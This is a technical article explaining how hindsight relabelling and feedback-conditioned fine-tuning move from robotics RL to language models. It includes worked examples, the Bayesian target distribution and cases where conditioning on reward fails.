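# Training language models on feedback as hindsight labels

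## Hindsight relabelling and how it came to language models

Training on hindsight labels means fine-tuning a language model on its own outputs, including the bad ones, with a label for each output in the input. The label is written after the output exists and describes what the output achieved or what feedback it received. Suppose someone asks a model for a two-sentence summary of a news article and the model writes five sentences. The summary fails that request, but the same text would be a correct answer to "summarise this article in five sentences". The hindsight label here is "five sentences", though it could also be a score of 3 out of 10 or a reader's complaint that the summary is too long. Relabelling is the more specific step of replacing the original request with one that the output satisfies.

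Training on failures is useful when there are no good outputs to copy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given outputs for given inputs, so it needs outputs worth copying. Often nobody has written, for example, a good two-sentence summary, and the trainer has only a judgement of what the model wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and error, this judgement is expressed as a number called the reward. The language model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for an input.

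Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements in two stages. People say which of several outputs they prefer, and the trainer fits a separate reward model to those preferences. RL then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, criticise this method as complex, sensitive to its settings and in need of extra networks. Filtered fine-tuning is much simpler. The trainer samples many outputs, keeps the ones that a person or a program judges good, and runs SFT on those. But this discards the five-sentence summary, along with whatever the model could have learned from it about sentence counts.

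Conditional fine-tuning is SFT on both good and bad outputs, with each output's label included in the input. This label is called the condition. When the trained model is used, the user or a fixed prompt supplies the condition that describes a good result. The idea comes from work on simulated robots, where early attempts fail so often that discarding the failures would leave almost nothing to learn from.

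### A reward only at the goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, studied a learner whose goal changes from one occasion to the next and presented DG-learning, an algorithm that applies what it learns about one goal to others. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains: Preliminary Results*, defines the reward for such problems as positive in the goal situation and zero everywhere else. Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, so quicker routes to the goal are worth more.

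In current notation, the learner, or agent, takes an action a in state s and reaches a new state s′. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes a goal g as input and chooses actions to reach it. Many methods also learn a value function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the total discounted future reward if the agent takes action a in state s while pursuing g. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues showed how to train a single neural network to estimate this value for many goals by including the goal in its input. Later work on relabelling builds directly on these networks, which they called universal value function approximators.

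Including the goal in the input does not make rewards less sparse. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never leave a box on one particular spot of a table. If the reward is −1 at every step until the box is there, every step of a failed attempt gets −1 whatever the arm did, so the learner has no basis for preferring one action to another.

The traditional remedy is a shaped reward, a formula that gives credit for partial progress, such as getting closer to the goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) cite a brick-stacking project whose formula had five terms that each needed careful weighting. Their own simpler, distance-based formulas failed on every robot task they tried. They suggest this happened because distance does not measure the same thing as success, and because the formulas penalise moving the box in the wrong direction, which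 led some of their agents to leave it alone.

### Replaying a failure under another goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduce hindsight experience replay (HER) with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. In standard RL, the shot earns no reward. But it would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, and a method that could use that fact would learn nearly as much from a miss as from a hit.

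1. The agent receives a goal g and acts until the attempt ends. The program stores every transition (s, a, s′), together with g and the reward, in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. The program picks a substitute goal g′ from among the states that the attempt did reach.
3. It recomputes the reward of each transition as if g′ had been the goal all along, and stores these relabelled copies beside the originals.
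4. A value learner trains on random samples from the buffer, originals and copies together.

The procedure needs a test for whether a state satisfies a goal, and a map m(s) that returns, for any state s, some goal that s satisfies. When a goal is a complete state, m(s) is s. When a goal is a position for a box, m(s) is the box's position in s. Both the test and the map are trivial to write in a simulator, but not for language.

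Relabelling also requires an off-policy learner, one that can learn from actions that another policy chose, because the agent picked its actions with g in its input and the update now concerns g′. The recorded s′ stays true under any goal, since the goal influences which action the agent picks but not what that action does. Value learners in the Q-learning family qualify because their update depends on where an action led, not on why the agent took it.

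Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem to show the effect. A state is a string of n bits, an action flips one of them, and every attempt begins with a random string and a random target. If n = 4, the start is 0100 and the target is 1011, all four bits differ, so an agent limited to four flips succeeds only by flipping each bit exactly once. The agent makes the four flips below, with each flip scored by the string it leads to.

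| Flip | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward, target 1011 | Reward, target 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0100 | third | 0110 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0110 | first | 1110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1110 | third | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1100 | fourth | 1101 | −1 | 0 |

All four flips in the attempt earn the same penalty under the original target. If the final string, 1101, replaces that target, the last flip earns 0 instead, and the agent can learn from the difference.

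A value learner spreads that 0 back to the earlier flips. Its training target for each transition is r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g′), which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimated value from the next state. The paper sets the discount γ to 0.98. If we assume for simplicity that an attempt stops once the string matches the goal, flipping the fourth bit of 1100 has the value 0. The flip before it, of the third bit of 1110, has the value −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the one before that, of the first bit of 0110, has −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The opening flip has a value of about −2.94.

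That opening flip was wasted, since the agent undid it two moves later. A value learner can learn this from other attempts. Suppose the buffer also holds a failed attempt whose original target was 1101, and which began by flipping the first bit of 0100 to give 1100. The learner already estimates that 1100 is one flip from the goal, so it gives this opening move a value of −1, higher than the −2.94 it gives the wasted flip. It has then found a route that combines moves from two failed attempts and that neither attempt followed.

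An ordinary deep Q-network solved the bit-flipping task for strings of up to 50 bits with the relabelled copies in the buffer, but only up to 13 bits without them. A 13-bit string has 8,192 possible states, few enough for an agent to hit the target by chance occasionally, while a 50-bit string has about 10¹⁵. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that bonuses for exploring new states, the other standard answer to rare rewards, would not help here because the agent already sees plenty of variety and the space is too big to search. The space is also far too big to cover with substitute goals, so the network must be generalising to targets it has never encountered.

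The choice of substitute goal matters more than one might expect. The paper compares four rules:

- "Final" uses the last state of the attempt, as in the table.
- "Future" draws k random states that the same attempt reached after the transition in question. For the second flip in the table it could draw 1100 or 1101.
- "Episode" draws k random states from anywhere in the same attempt, including ones that the agent had already left behind.
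- "Random" draws k states from the whole of training so far.

They tested these rules on a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The three tasks were to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Pushing and lifting counted as successes when the object ended within 7 cm of the target, sliding when it ended within 20 cm. Every rule except "random" solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. Only "future" did so for sliding, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. Results got worse above 8 because attempts with their original goals became too small a share of the training data.

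DDPG, the value-learning method they used for the arm, solved none of the three tasks without HER. Replacing HER with an exploration bonus produced only some progress on sliding. For lifting, half of the training attempts started from a recorded state with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table. They also tested the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise in the observed positions. Ten trials show little more than that the transfer is possible.

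Another experiment, which matters a good deal for language models, tested whether HER helps when only one goal matters. In the earlier experiments, the arm had many equally likely goals, so every substitute goal was one that an operator might ask for. Andrychowicz and colleagues reran the tasks with the same goal in every attempt. DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone, so practice at reaching other places had helped the arm reach the intended one. The arm learned even faster when the goals varied during training, and the authors recommend varying them even when only one matters.

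The method has stayed in use largely unchanged. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes it in its original form for chemical and process engineers, and *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with an anticipatory classifier system, a quite different kind of learner.

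### Dropping the value function

HER trains a value learner on the relabelled data, and this is the unstable part of the method. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) note that a version pairing HER with TD3, a successor of DDPG, uses a policy, a value function, and a slowly updated copy of each. All four have to work for the method to perform well.

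Relabelling offers a way round this. If an attempt ended in state 1101, then it is a successful demonstration of how to get to 1101, and there is an old and stable method for learning from demonstrations, which is to copy them. Ghosh and colleagues credit the observation about relabelling to Kaelbling, who had shown that a transition recorded under one goal can serve any other goal whose reward one can compute. What they add is that nobody needs to compute the reward. Their algorithm, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), samples a goal, lets the current policy attempt it, relabels the attempt with what it reached, and then runs supervised learning on everything collected so far. The training objective is to maximise

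E[log π(a | s, g = the state reached h steps later, h)],

the average log-probability that the policy gives to the action actually taken, when its input names the state that the agent did in fact reach and the number of steps h it took to get there. Any later state in the attempt will serve as the goal. The four flips in the table give ten training examples this way, and an attempt of 50 steps, the length in the paper's experiments, gives more than a thousand.

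GCSL defines success a little differently, rewarding the agent for being at the goal when time runs out, with no bonus for getting there early. By this definition the wasted flip in the table is not a mistake, because an agent that has to make exactly four flips between 0100 and 1101 must waste two of them. However, Ghosh and colleagues left the number of remaining steps out of the input in their implementation. A policy trained that way would learn flipping the third bit as one of the ways to get from 0100 to 1101, and nothing would correct it. They acknowledge that GCSL could in theory learn roundabout routes, but report that it learned fairly direct ones in their tests. The next section discusses when copying relabelled attempts leads to the best behaviour and when it does not.

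"Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning" compared GCSL with TD3 plus HER and with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly from rewards, on five simulated tasks: moving through rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft in a video game, opening a door, and turning an object with a robotic claw. GCSL won by a wide margin on pushing and on the claw, won narrowly on the landing game, and lost slightly to PPO on the door. Its results also varied less than those of TD3 plus HER across nine combinations of network size and update frequency.

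Two of the control experiments are relevant to language models. Learning was much slower when all the attempts came from one fixed policy, with no new ones collected as the policy improved. It also slowed when old attempts were discarded and the model trained only on fresh ones. Training should therefore use both new and old data. GCSL's acknowledged weakness is exploration, because it finds new behaviour only through the randomness in its own actions.

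The outcome given as input in GCSL is a place, whereas in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) it is a reward. Ordinary RL predicts the reward from a situation, but upside-down RL takes a command, made up of a desired reward and a time limit, and outputs an action. For every pair of moments in the agent's past, the program adds up the reward collected between them and trains the network to respond to a command for exactly that reward in that time by repeating what the agent did. A history of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such commands. Stretches with little reward are useful too, because they are correct examples of how to earn little.

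When the trained network is used, the operator commands a large reward. Schmidhuber suggests a known upper bound, or twice the highest total the agent has achieved, and relies on the network to make the difficult extrapolation from commands it has seen to one it has not. A more cautious variant in the same paper adds a second kind of command, "more than this much", and trains the network with it on every stretch of past experience whose reward exceeded the stated amount. The operator can then ask for more than the best reward seen so far. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) ran the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Schmidhuber, who was one of the team, reports that even this pilot version beat traditional methods on certain difficult problems.

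In the same year, Kumar and colleagues proposed reward-conditioned policies, which follow the same plan. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the training loss as a single squared error, ‖a − π(s, r)‖², where a is the action the agent took and π(s, r) is the action the policy proposes given the state s and the reward r that followed. When using the trained policy, one sets r to the maximum.

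Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, applied this plan to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It represents an attempt as one long sequence that lists, in order, the total reward still to come, the state and the action at each moment. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. To use it, the operator enters a high total at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the total is always the reward still to be earned. Chen and colleagues trained only on recorded attempts and collected no new ones during training. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that conditioning on reward has had most of its success in this setting. Very little RL remains in the procedure, since the network reads a description of an outcome and predicts the next item in a sequence that led to it.

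### From goals to instructions

A language model that follows instructions can be read as a goal-conditioned policy. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the instruction is the goal, the query and the text so far are the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) is the action. On this reading, the methods above apply to every such model.

| | Robot pushing a box | Language model |
|---|---|---|
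| Goal | where the box should end up | the instruction, or the feedback that the output should earn |
| State | positions and speeds of the arm and the box | the query and the text so far |
| Action | a small movement of the gripper | the next token |
| Effect of an action | the arm and perhaps the box move | the token joins the text |
| Substitute goal | where the box did end up | an instruction or feedback that fits the finished text |

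Hindsight relabelling suits language models better than robots in one respect. It depends on actions having the same effect whatever the goal. Friction and slipping can change the effect of a robot's action, but a language model's token is added to the text in the same way under every instruction.

The last row is the difficult one. For the box, m(s) returns three coordinates, but someone or something has to describe what a text achieved. Robotics researchers ran into this problem first, when they began to give robots goals in words.

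Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, consider a robot that is told to "reach the green cube" but touches the blue one. Their first method uses a hand-written generator to change the instruction to "reach the blue cube". This is feasible because the simulator provides the colour and shape of every object and the whole task has at most 81 distinct instructions. Their second method learns the generator. It trains a small network on successful attempts to predict the instruction from the sequence of states, then uses that network to relabel the failures. They report that learning to produce its own instructions can improve the agent's performance by one third. The "future" rule again outperformed "final".

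*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) explains why a hand-written generator doesn't work for open-ended language. Several instructions can fit the same result ("lift a banana" and "lift something yellow"), and no formula turns the state of a room into a sentence. The researchers instead used Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images. They had a simulated agent lift arbitrary objects, about 10,000 times, in a room with ten objects whose names it had never learned. Flamingo named the lifted object from the last frame of each attempt. The researchers then put that name into the instruction and trained the agent to imitate its own attempts under the new instructions.

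Before this training, the agent lifted the requested object 7.1% of the time, which is about chance. Afterwards it did so 64.4% of the time, compared with 97.9% when it was trained with perfect labels from the simulator. The attempts were the same in both cases, so the gap of more than 30 points comes from the poorer labels, only 54.7% of which contained the object's proper name. It is encouraging that the agent learned so much from labels that were so often wrong. But a relabelled attempt is a correct demonstration only when its label is true, and nothing guarantees that once another model writes the labels.

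Some language model outputs are easier to label than others. A short program can count the sentences in a summary. The answer to a sum or a logic puzzle can be checked against an answer key, which is the feedback Zhang and colleagues used in Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, described in a later section. Judging whether a summary is fair to the article requires human readers, or a reward model trained on their opinions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a score could also become an instruction, such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data".

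The robot's operator may well want the box at any spot on the table, but hardly any user of a language model wants an answer that ranks at 75%, or a wrong one. Outputs with bad labels are therefore worth training on only if the model learns something from them that also helps it produce outputs with the good label. The single-goal experiment with the robot arm is indirect evidence that this can happen. Moving a box takes much the same skill wherever the box has to go, but it is less obvious what a model can learn from a wrong proof that would help it write correct ones. With the summaries, at least, one can see what might carry over.

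### The procedure in four steps

The training method originated in robotics and has four basic steps. In these steps, x is the input, y is an output and ℓ is the label.

1. Sample. The trainer takes the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training, and draws several outputs for each input. Each sampled output is a rollout. Say that one article yields three summaries: the first has two sentences and is accurate, the second has two sentences and gives a wrong date, and the third has five sentences and is accurate.
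2. Obtain feedback. A program counts the sentences, and a person or another model checks the facts. Nobody has to write a better summary.
3. Label and train. The feedback becomes a short text, such as "two sentences, contains an error", and goes into the input beside the article. SFT then raises log π(y | x, ℓ), the log-probability of the summary given the article and the label. The trainer does this for all three summaries, where filtered fine-tuning would have kept only the first.
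4. Ask for the good label. At use the input holds a new article and the condition "two sentences, accurate".

The first summary is a direct example of what that last request asks for, the second is an example of keeping to two sentences, and the third is an example of getting the facts right. Without the first summary, the request would name a combination that the model had not seen in training for this article, and the model would have to combine what it had learned from the other two. Schmidhuber takes the same risk when he commands an agent to earn more reward than it ever has.

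The trainer can stop after one pass or repeat the process with samples from the newly trained model. Zhang and colleagues alternate between sampling and training, and GCSL's slow progress on data from a fixed policy is a reason to do the same. A model that has learned to respond to "two sentences, accurate" will produce more summaries that fit that label, so the next round of training will have more good examples with the label that users will ask for.

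## What the training optimises, and when it fails

With unlimited data and a network that could represent any distribution, training on labelled outputs would teach the model exactly the probability that Bayes' rule gives each output under each label. We can use this formula to work out when asking for the good label improves the results and when it makes them worse.

### The distribution the model learns

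Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derive the training target for verbal feedback. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives output y to input x, and let p(ℓ | x, y) be the probability that this output receives feedback ℓ. Feedback has a probability because it can vary for the same output, as when two readers disagree about a summary. The trainer samples an output and then obtains feedback on it, so the pair (y, ℓ) has probability π_ref(y | x) · p(ℓ | x, y).

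SFT maximises the average of log π(y | x, ℓ) over these pairs. Take only the pairs that share one label. The average log-probability of a set of samples is highest when the model's distribution matches the one they came from. So under the label ℓ, the best possible model produces each output as often as it occurs among the outputs with that label:

p(y | x, ℓ) = π_ref(y | x) · p(ℓ | x, y) / p(ℓ | x).

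The denominator, the overall rate at which the reference model's outputs receive ℓ, makes the probabilities sum to one. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) obtains the same formula for agents whose label is the total reward (called the return in RL).

Suppose the reference model gives three answers, A, B and C, to a question, and a reader praises some more often than others.

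| | Reference probability | Chance of praise | Product | Asked for praise, round 1 | Asked for praise, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Praise rate | 0.30 | | | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The products sum to 0.30, which is how often the reference model earns praise. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the new probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The reader likes C best, but B is now the most likely answer because the reference model gives it three times as often as C. With the new probabilities, the praise rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54.

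For the second round, the trainer samples from the new model with "praise" in the input, collects fresh feedback and trains again. This multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of praise once more and raises the rate of praise to about 0.69. After ten rounds the model would give C about 99% of the time, and the rate would be just under 0.9, which is C's chance of praise and the highest of the three.

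The formula is simple, but generating text with it still requires a trained network. Luo and colleagues point out that the chance of praise is defined only for a finished output, so it can't guide the choice of the next token. The trained network predicts each token from the label and the text so far. Sampling from these predictions reproduces the formula for whole outputs, since the model's own choices are the only source of randomness between tokens. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore counts as a single step in what follows, as long as no user or tool intervenes.

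### The same target as a reward problem

The conditioned model also solves a problem of the kind that RLHF poses. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Write ℓ⁺ for the good label, take log p(ℓ⁺ | x, y) as the reward, and maximise

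E_π[log p(ℓ⁺ | x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Both terms are averages over the policy's own outputs, so they combine into the average of log[π_ref(y | x) · p(ℓ⁺ | x, y) / π(y | x)]. By the formula above, the numerator equals p(y | x, ℓ⁺) · p(ℓ⁺ | x). The whole expression is therefore

log p(ℓ⁺ | x) − KL(π ‖ p(· | x, ℓ⁺)).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, which happens when π is the conditioned model. In the example, that model scores −1.20 in natural logarithms. The unchanged reference model scores −1.60 because its answers receive too little praise, and a policy that always answers C scores −2.41 because it diverges too far from the reference.

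The reward is the logarithm of the probability of praise, so going from a 1% to a 2% chance adds as much reward as going from 50% to 100%. An output that can never earn praise has a reward of minus infinity, so the conditioned model never produces it. Luo and colleagues show that if the feedback is a reliable check of correctness, the conditioned model also maximises a plain reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, with no penalty. Any policy that gives only correct answers would do that, and the conditioned model is the one that keeps those answers in the same proportions to each other as in the reference model.

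The equivalence is a special case of a general result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy for any reward r as π_ref · exp(r), rescaled to sum to one, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives π_ref · exp(r/β) for a penalty with weight β. If r is the log-probability of praise, exp(r/β) is the probability of praise raised to the power 1/β. One round of conditioning therefore corresponds to β = 1, and two rounds to β = 1/2. Each extra round weakens the effective penalty for departing from the reference model, whereas in RLHF the trainer sets the penalty's strength in advance.

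RL and SFT share this optimum but minimise different divergences. As the last expression shows, RL minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), which is an average over the policy's own outputs. Doing this directly requires log p(ℓ⁺ | x, y), the log-probability that a human reader will praise the text, which nobody can compute exactly. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), which is an average over outputs from the target, so it requires only labelled examples. Because purely positive examples may be scarce, Luo and colleagues train on all labels at once, each towards its own target.

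Both divergences are zero at the same policy, so the choice between them matters only when the network cannot match that policy exactly. Suppose that half of the praised texts use only British spelling and half use only American, and that the network cannot keep track of which one it started with. Forward KL heavily penalises the network for giving a low probability to any praised text, so the network does best by choosing each spelling half the time, word by word, which produces mixtures that nobody praised. Reverse KL penalises the network for producing texts outside the target, so the network uses only one spelling. SFT thus tends to preserve variety but produce some bad outputs, while RL tends to lose variety.

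### Why the praise rate cannot fall

For single answers, the improvement in the table is not a matter of luck with the numbers. Let q(y) be the chance that output y earns praise, and let m be its average under the reference model, which is the old praise rate. The conditioned model gives y with probability π_ref(y | x) · q(y) / m, so its praise rate is

Σ π_ref(y | x) · q(y)² / m = E[q²] / m.

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, E[q²] = m² + Var(q). Therefore

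new rate = m + Var(q) / m.

A variance is never negative, so the rate cannot fall. In the example the variance is 0.072, so the new rate is 0.30 + 0.072 / 0.30 = 0.54. If every output had the same chance of praise, the rate would stay the same, because the label would carry no information about which outputs are better.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version that also covers agents acting over many steps. An action's advantage is the reward the agent can expect after taking it, minus the reward it expects on average from the same state. Multiplying each action's probability by any non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage grows, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one, cannot lower the expected reward.

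The formula for single answers gives an unrealistic result when feedback is certain. In that case, q is always 0 or 1, its variance is m(1 − m), and the new rate is m + (1 − m) = 1. A model that solves 30% of mathematics problems would therefore solve all of them after one round. The formula assumes that the trainer has sampled every problem without limit, so the network has already learned which answers pass. On a new problem, the network still has to work out the answer, and adding the word "correct" to the input doesn't make it better at algebra.

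The proof also concerns only praise. If readers tend to praise confident answers, right or wrong, the model becomes more confident, and nothing in the formula prevents it from being wrong more often.

### What the failures can add

If the only labels are "pass" and "fail", the training loss splits into two sums, one over the passing outputs and one over the failing outputs, each with its label in the input. The first sum is the loss of filtered fine-tuning with the word "pass" added to the input. If each label had its own network, the failing outputs would not affect the model's behaviour under "pass".

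The formula for the target leads to the same conclusion, because with unlimited data p(y | x, pass) is the distribution of outputs that pass the filter. This holds for any fixed label, so a model asked for "two sentences, accurate" has the same target as one fine-tuned only on summaries with that label. Conditional fine-tuning lets one model respond to many labels, where filtering would need a separate model for each, but this doesn't help a user who only ever wants the good label.

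The failures contain information about the successes. The reference distribution is a mixture of successes and failures, π_ref(y | x) = p(pass | x) · p(y | x, pass) + p(fail | x) · p(y | x, fail), so anyone who knew the reference model, the distribution of failures and the pass rate exactly could find the distribution of successes by subtraction. However, no term in the SFT loss enforces this relation. The two labels are linked only through the network's shared parameters, so an update on a failed output also changes what the network predicts under "pass".

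That link can be useful when data is limited. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare conditioning on reward with training only on the best-scoring fraction of recorded attempts, such as the top tenth, and discarding the rest. They expect conditioning to do better when low-scoring attempts still contain useful information about how to interact with the environment. But the conditioned network has to learn how to behave at every level of reward, so it may need to be larger, which would cancel some of the benefit.

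Frans and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to train a single network on actions labelled good and bad. On simulated robot tasks, it generally performed better than separate networks for each label, which they attribute to its shared internal representations. Their method also pushes the policy further than the label alone would, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures. A later section covers direct tests against filtered fine-tuning on language models.

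### Outputs the reference model never produces

The formula multiplies by π_ref(y | x), so if the reference model gives a certain proof zero probability, the target does too. Feedback on other outputs can't change this, and neither can repeating the process. Language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has the same effect in practice. If the trainer draws eight samples per question, an answer with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from more than 99% of the sets of eight.

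Luo and colleagues note that their target is defined only for feedback that the reference model's outputs can receive. If no sampled summary had received the label "two sentences, accurate", the formula would not determine what the model should do when asked for it. They hope that a language model will combine the labels it has seen because it already understands the words, much as an image generator can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen a picture of one. This may well work, but it depends on how the network generalises, and the theory does not guarantee it.

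### Luck

When the label is a numerical reward instead of praise, asking for a high reward can lower the average. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or bet on a coin flip that yields 10 or −10, and the reference policy chooses each option half the time. The trainer labels every attempt with its reward, and the user asks for 10. Only the bet ever yields 10, so the formula gives it a probability of 1, and the average reward falls from 2.5 to 0.

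This is consistent with the proof, which covers the frequency of a label, not the average reward. The user asked for the label "10", and its frequency rose from 25% to 50%.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a case in which asking for even a modest reward goes wrong. The agent has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble averages −2.5 but gives exactly 1 often enough to account for a third of all attempts with that reward. An agent asked for 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would give it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the network has learned the correct conditional distribution.

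Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two more one-step examples, both with a small number ε. Here ε is 0.01.

- One action always pays 0.99. The other pays 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. An agent asked for 1 always picks the second and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but the user has to know that 0.99 is the right number.
- The good action pays 1 with a probability of 99%, but the reference policy picks it only 1% of the time. The bad action pays 1 with a probability of 1%, and the policy picks it the other 99% of the time. Exactly half of the attempts that earned 1 used the bad action, so the agent averages 0.50. No other request does better, because the only other reward in the data is 0.

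A second round of sampling and training helps in the second example but not in the first. In the second example, the agent asked for 1 now picks both actions equally often. If the trainer collects new data from it and trains again, the average rises to 0.98, as the formula for the praise rate predicts. In the first example, the agent no longer picks the better action at all, so repeating the process doesn't change its behaviour.

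When a model writes a single answer, this kind of luck enters only through the feedback. Suppose every reader gives one answer 8 out of 10, while another answer gets 10 from half the readers and 2 from the rest. A model asked for a 10 will write the second kind of answer, although it averages only 6. Asking for "at least 8" is safer, since the first answer always gets such a score and the second does only half the time. The problem disappears with noisy pass/fail labels, because an answer's average reward is then the frequency of its good label.

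Most proposed fixes label an attempt with the average reward for such attempts, rather than the reward it happened to get. For single answers, the trainer can collect several ratings of each output and use their mean as the label. In the coin-flip example, every gamble would then be labelled 0 and every safe choice 5, so a request for 5 would produce the safe choice. In his proposal for upside-down RL, Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards in unpredictable environments, and he intended the plain version only for deterministic ones.

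Averages are harder to compute for long attempts, because no two are alike. Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned agent can reach a goal every time if and only if knowing that an attempt succeeded gives no information about how the chance events in it turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group also gives no information about those events. One network assigns each attempt to a group, and a second uses the group to try to predict what the environment will do next. The first network is trained to make the group useless for that prediction but useful for predicting the agent's own actions. ESPER then labels each attempt with its group's average reward.

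ESPER was tested on three tasks that involve chance, where the best possible score is 1. CQL learns a value function from recorded data.

| | Conditioned on actual reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Frans and colleagues also average out luck by labelling each action as good or bad according to whether its estimated advantage is positive. The sure 5 is above the average of 2.5 and the gamble is below it, so a model asked for a "good" action makes the safe choice. For agents, estimating the advantage usually means training a value function, the unstable component that Ghosh and colleagues had set out to avoid.

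### Collecting data under several requests

In the second round of the worked example, the trainer asked for praise every time. Many methods instead sample under varied requests and relabel each output with whatever it achieved. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make a policy worse at every round.

They split each round of training into two steps. The first, relabelling, discards the original request, so the pooled data reflect an average of the policies for all the requests. The second, training, reweights this average policy by the chance of achieving each goal. As before, the second step is an improvement, but only over the average policy. If the initial policy already responded well to each request, it may have been better than both the average and the reweighted policy. In their first example, with two tasks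 and a single decision, one round produces a result about 13% worse than the initial policies.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It amounts to a box with two buttons. The left button lights a red lamp with probability 0.6 and a green one otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. Users ask for red and green equally often. The best policy presses left for red and right for green, and succeeds 60% of the time.

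Half of this best policy's presses were left and half were right. Of the attempts that ended in red, 60% used the left button, so a new policy trained on the relabelled attempts presses left for red only 60% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Further rounds don't change this rate, because the pooled data are again half left and half right. If the buttons worked reliably, every attempt that ended in red would have used the left one, and relabelling would do no harm. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the method cannot converge to the best policy whenever two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

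Filtering doesn't have this problem. If the trainer keeps only the attempts that achieved their original request, every remaining attempt at red used the left button, and training leaves the best policy unchanged. A relabelled failure is misleading here because it turns a press of the right button that happened to light the red lamp into an example of how to get red.

This problem matters for a language model only if the same input appears with several requests, since outputs for different articles do not mix, and the label is partly random. Sentence counts are safe because they don't depend on chance. The risk is greater with labels such as "funny" and "moving" if the trainer asks for both kinds of poem on the same subject and readers often disagree about which kind they got.

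The first of two repairs applies when only one result matters. The trainer can sample under that request alone, so there is nothing to average. Eysenbach and colleagues show that training is then equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older RL method that copies each action with a weight proportional to its reward. They also show that repeated rounds lead to the best policy if every update is exact. This repair is the natural choice for a chatbot whose users always want the good answer.

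When several requests matter, they propose training a second model, π_N, on the same data without any labels, so that it learns the average policy. The policy for the next round is

π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s) × β(a | s, e),

rescaled to sum to one, where e is the request and β is the policy that collected the data. The ratio cancels the averaging. For red, it is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 for the left button and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the right, and multiplying the best policy by these leaves it unchanged. Their proof of convergence also requires discarding attempts for which the old policies for the two requests differ too much, but they found this unnecessary in practice.

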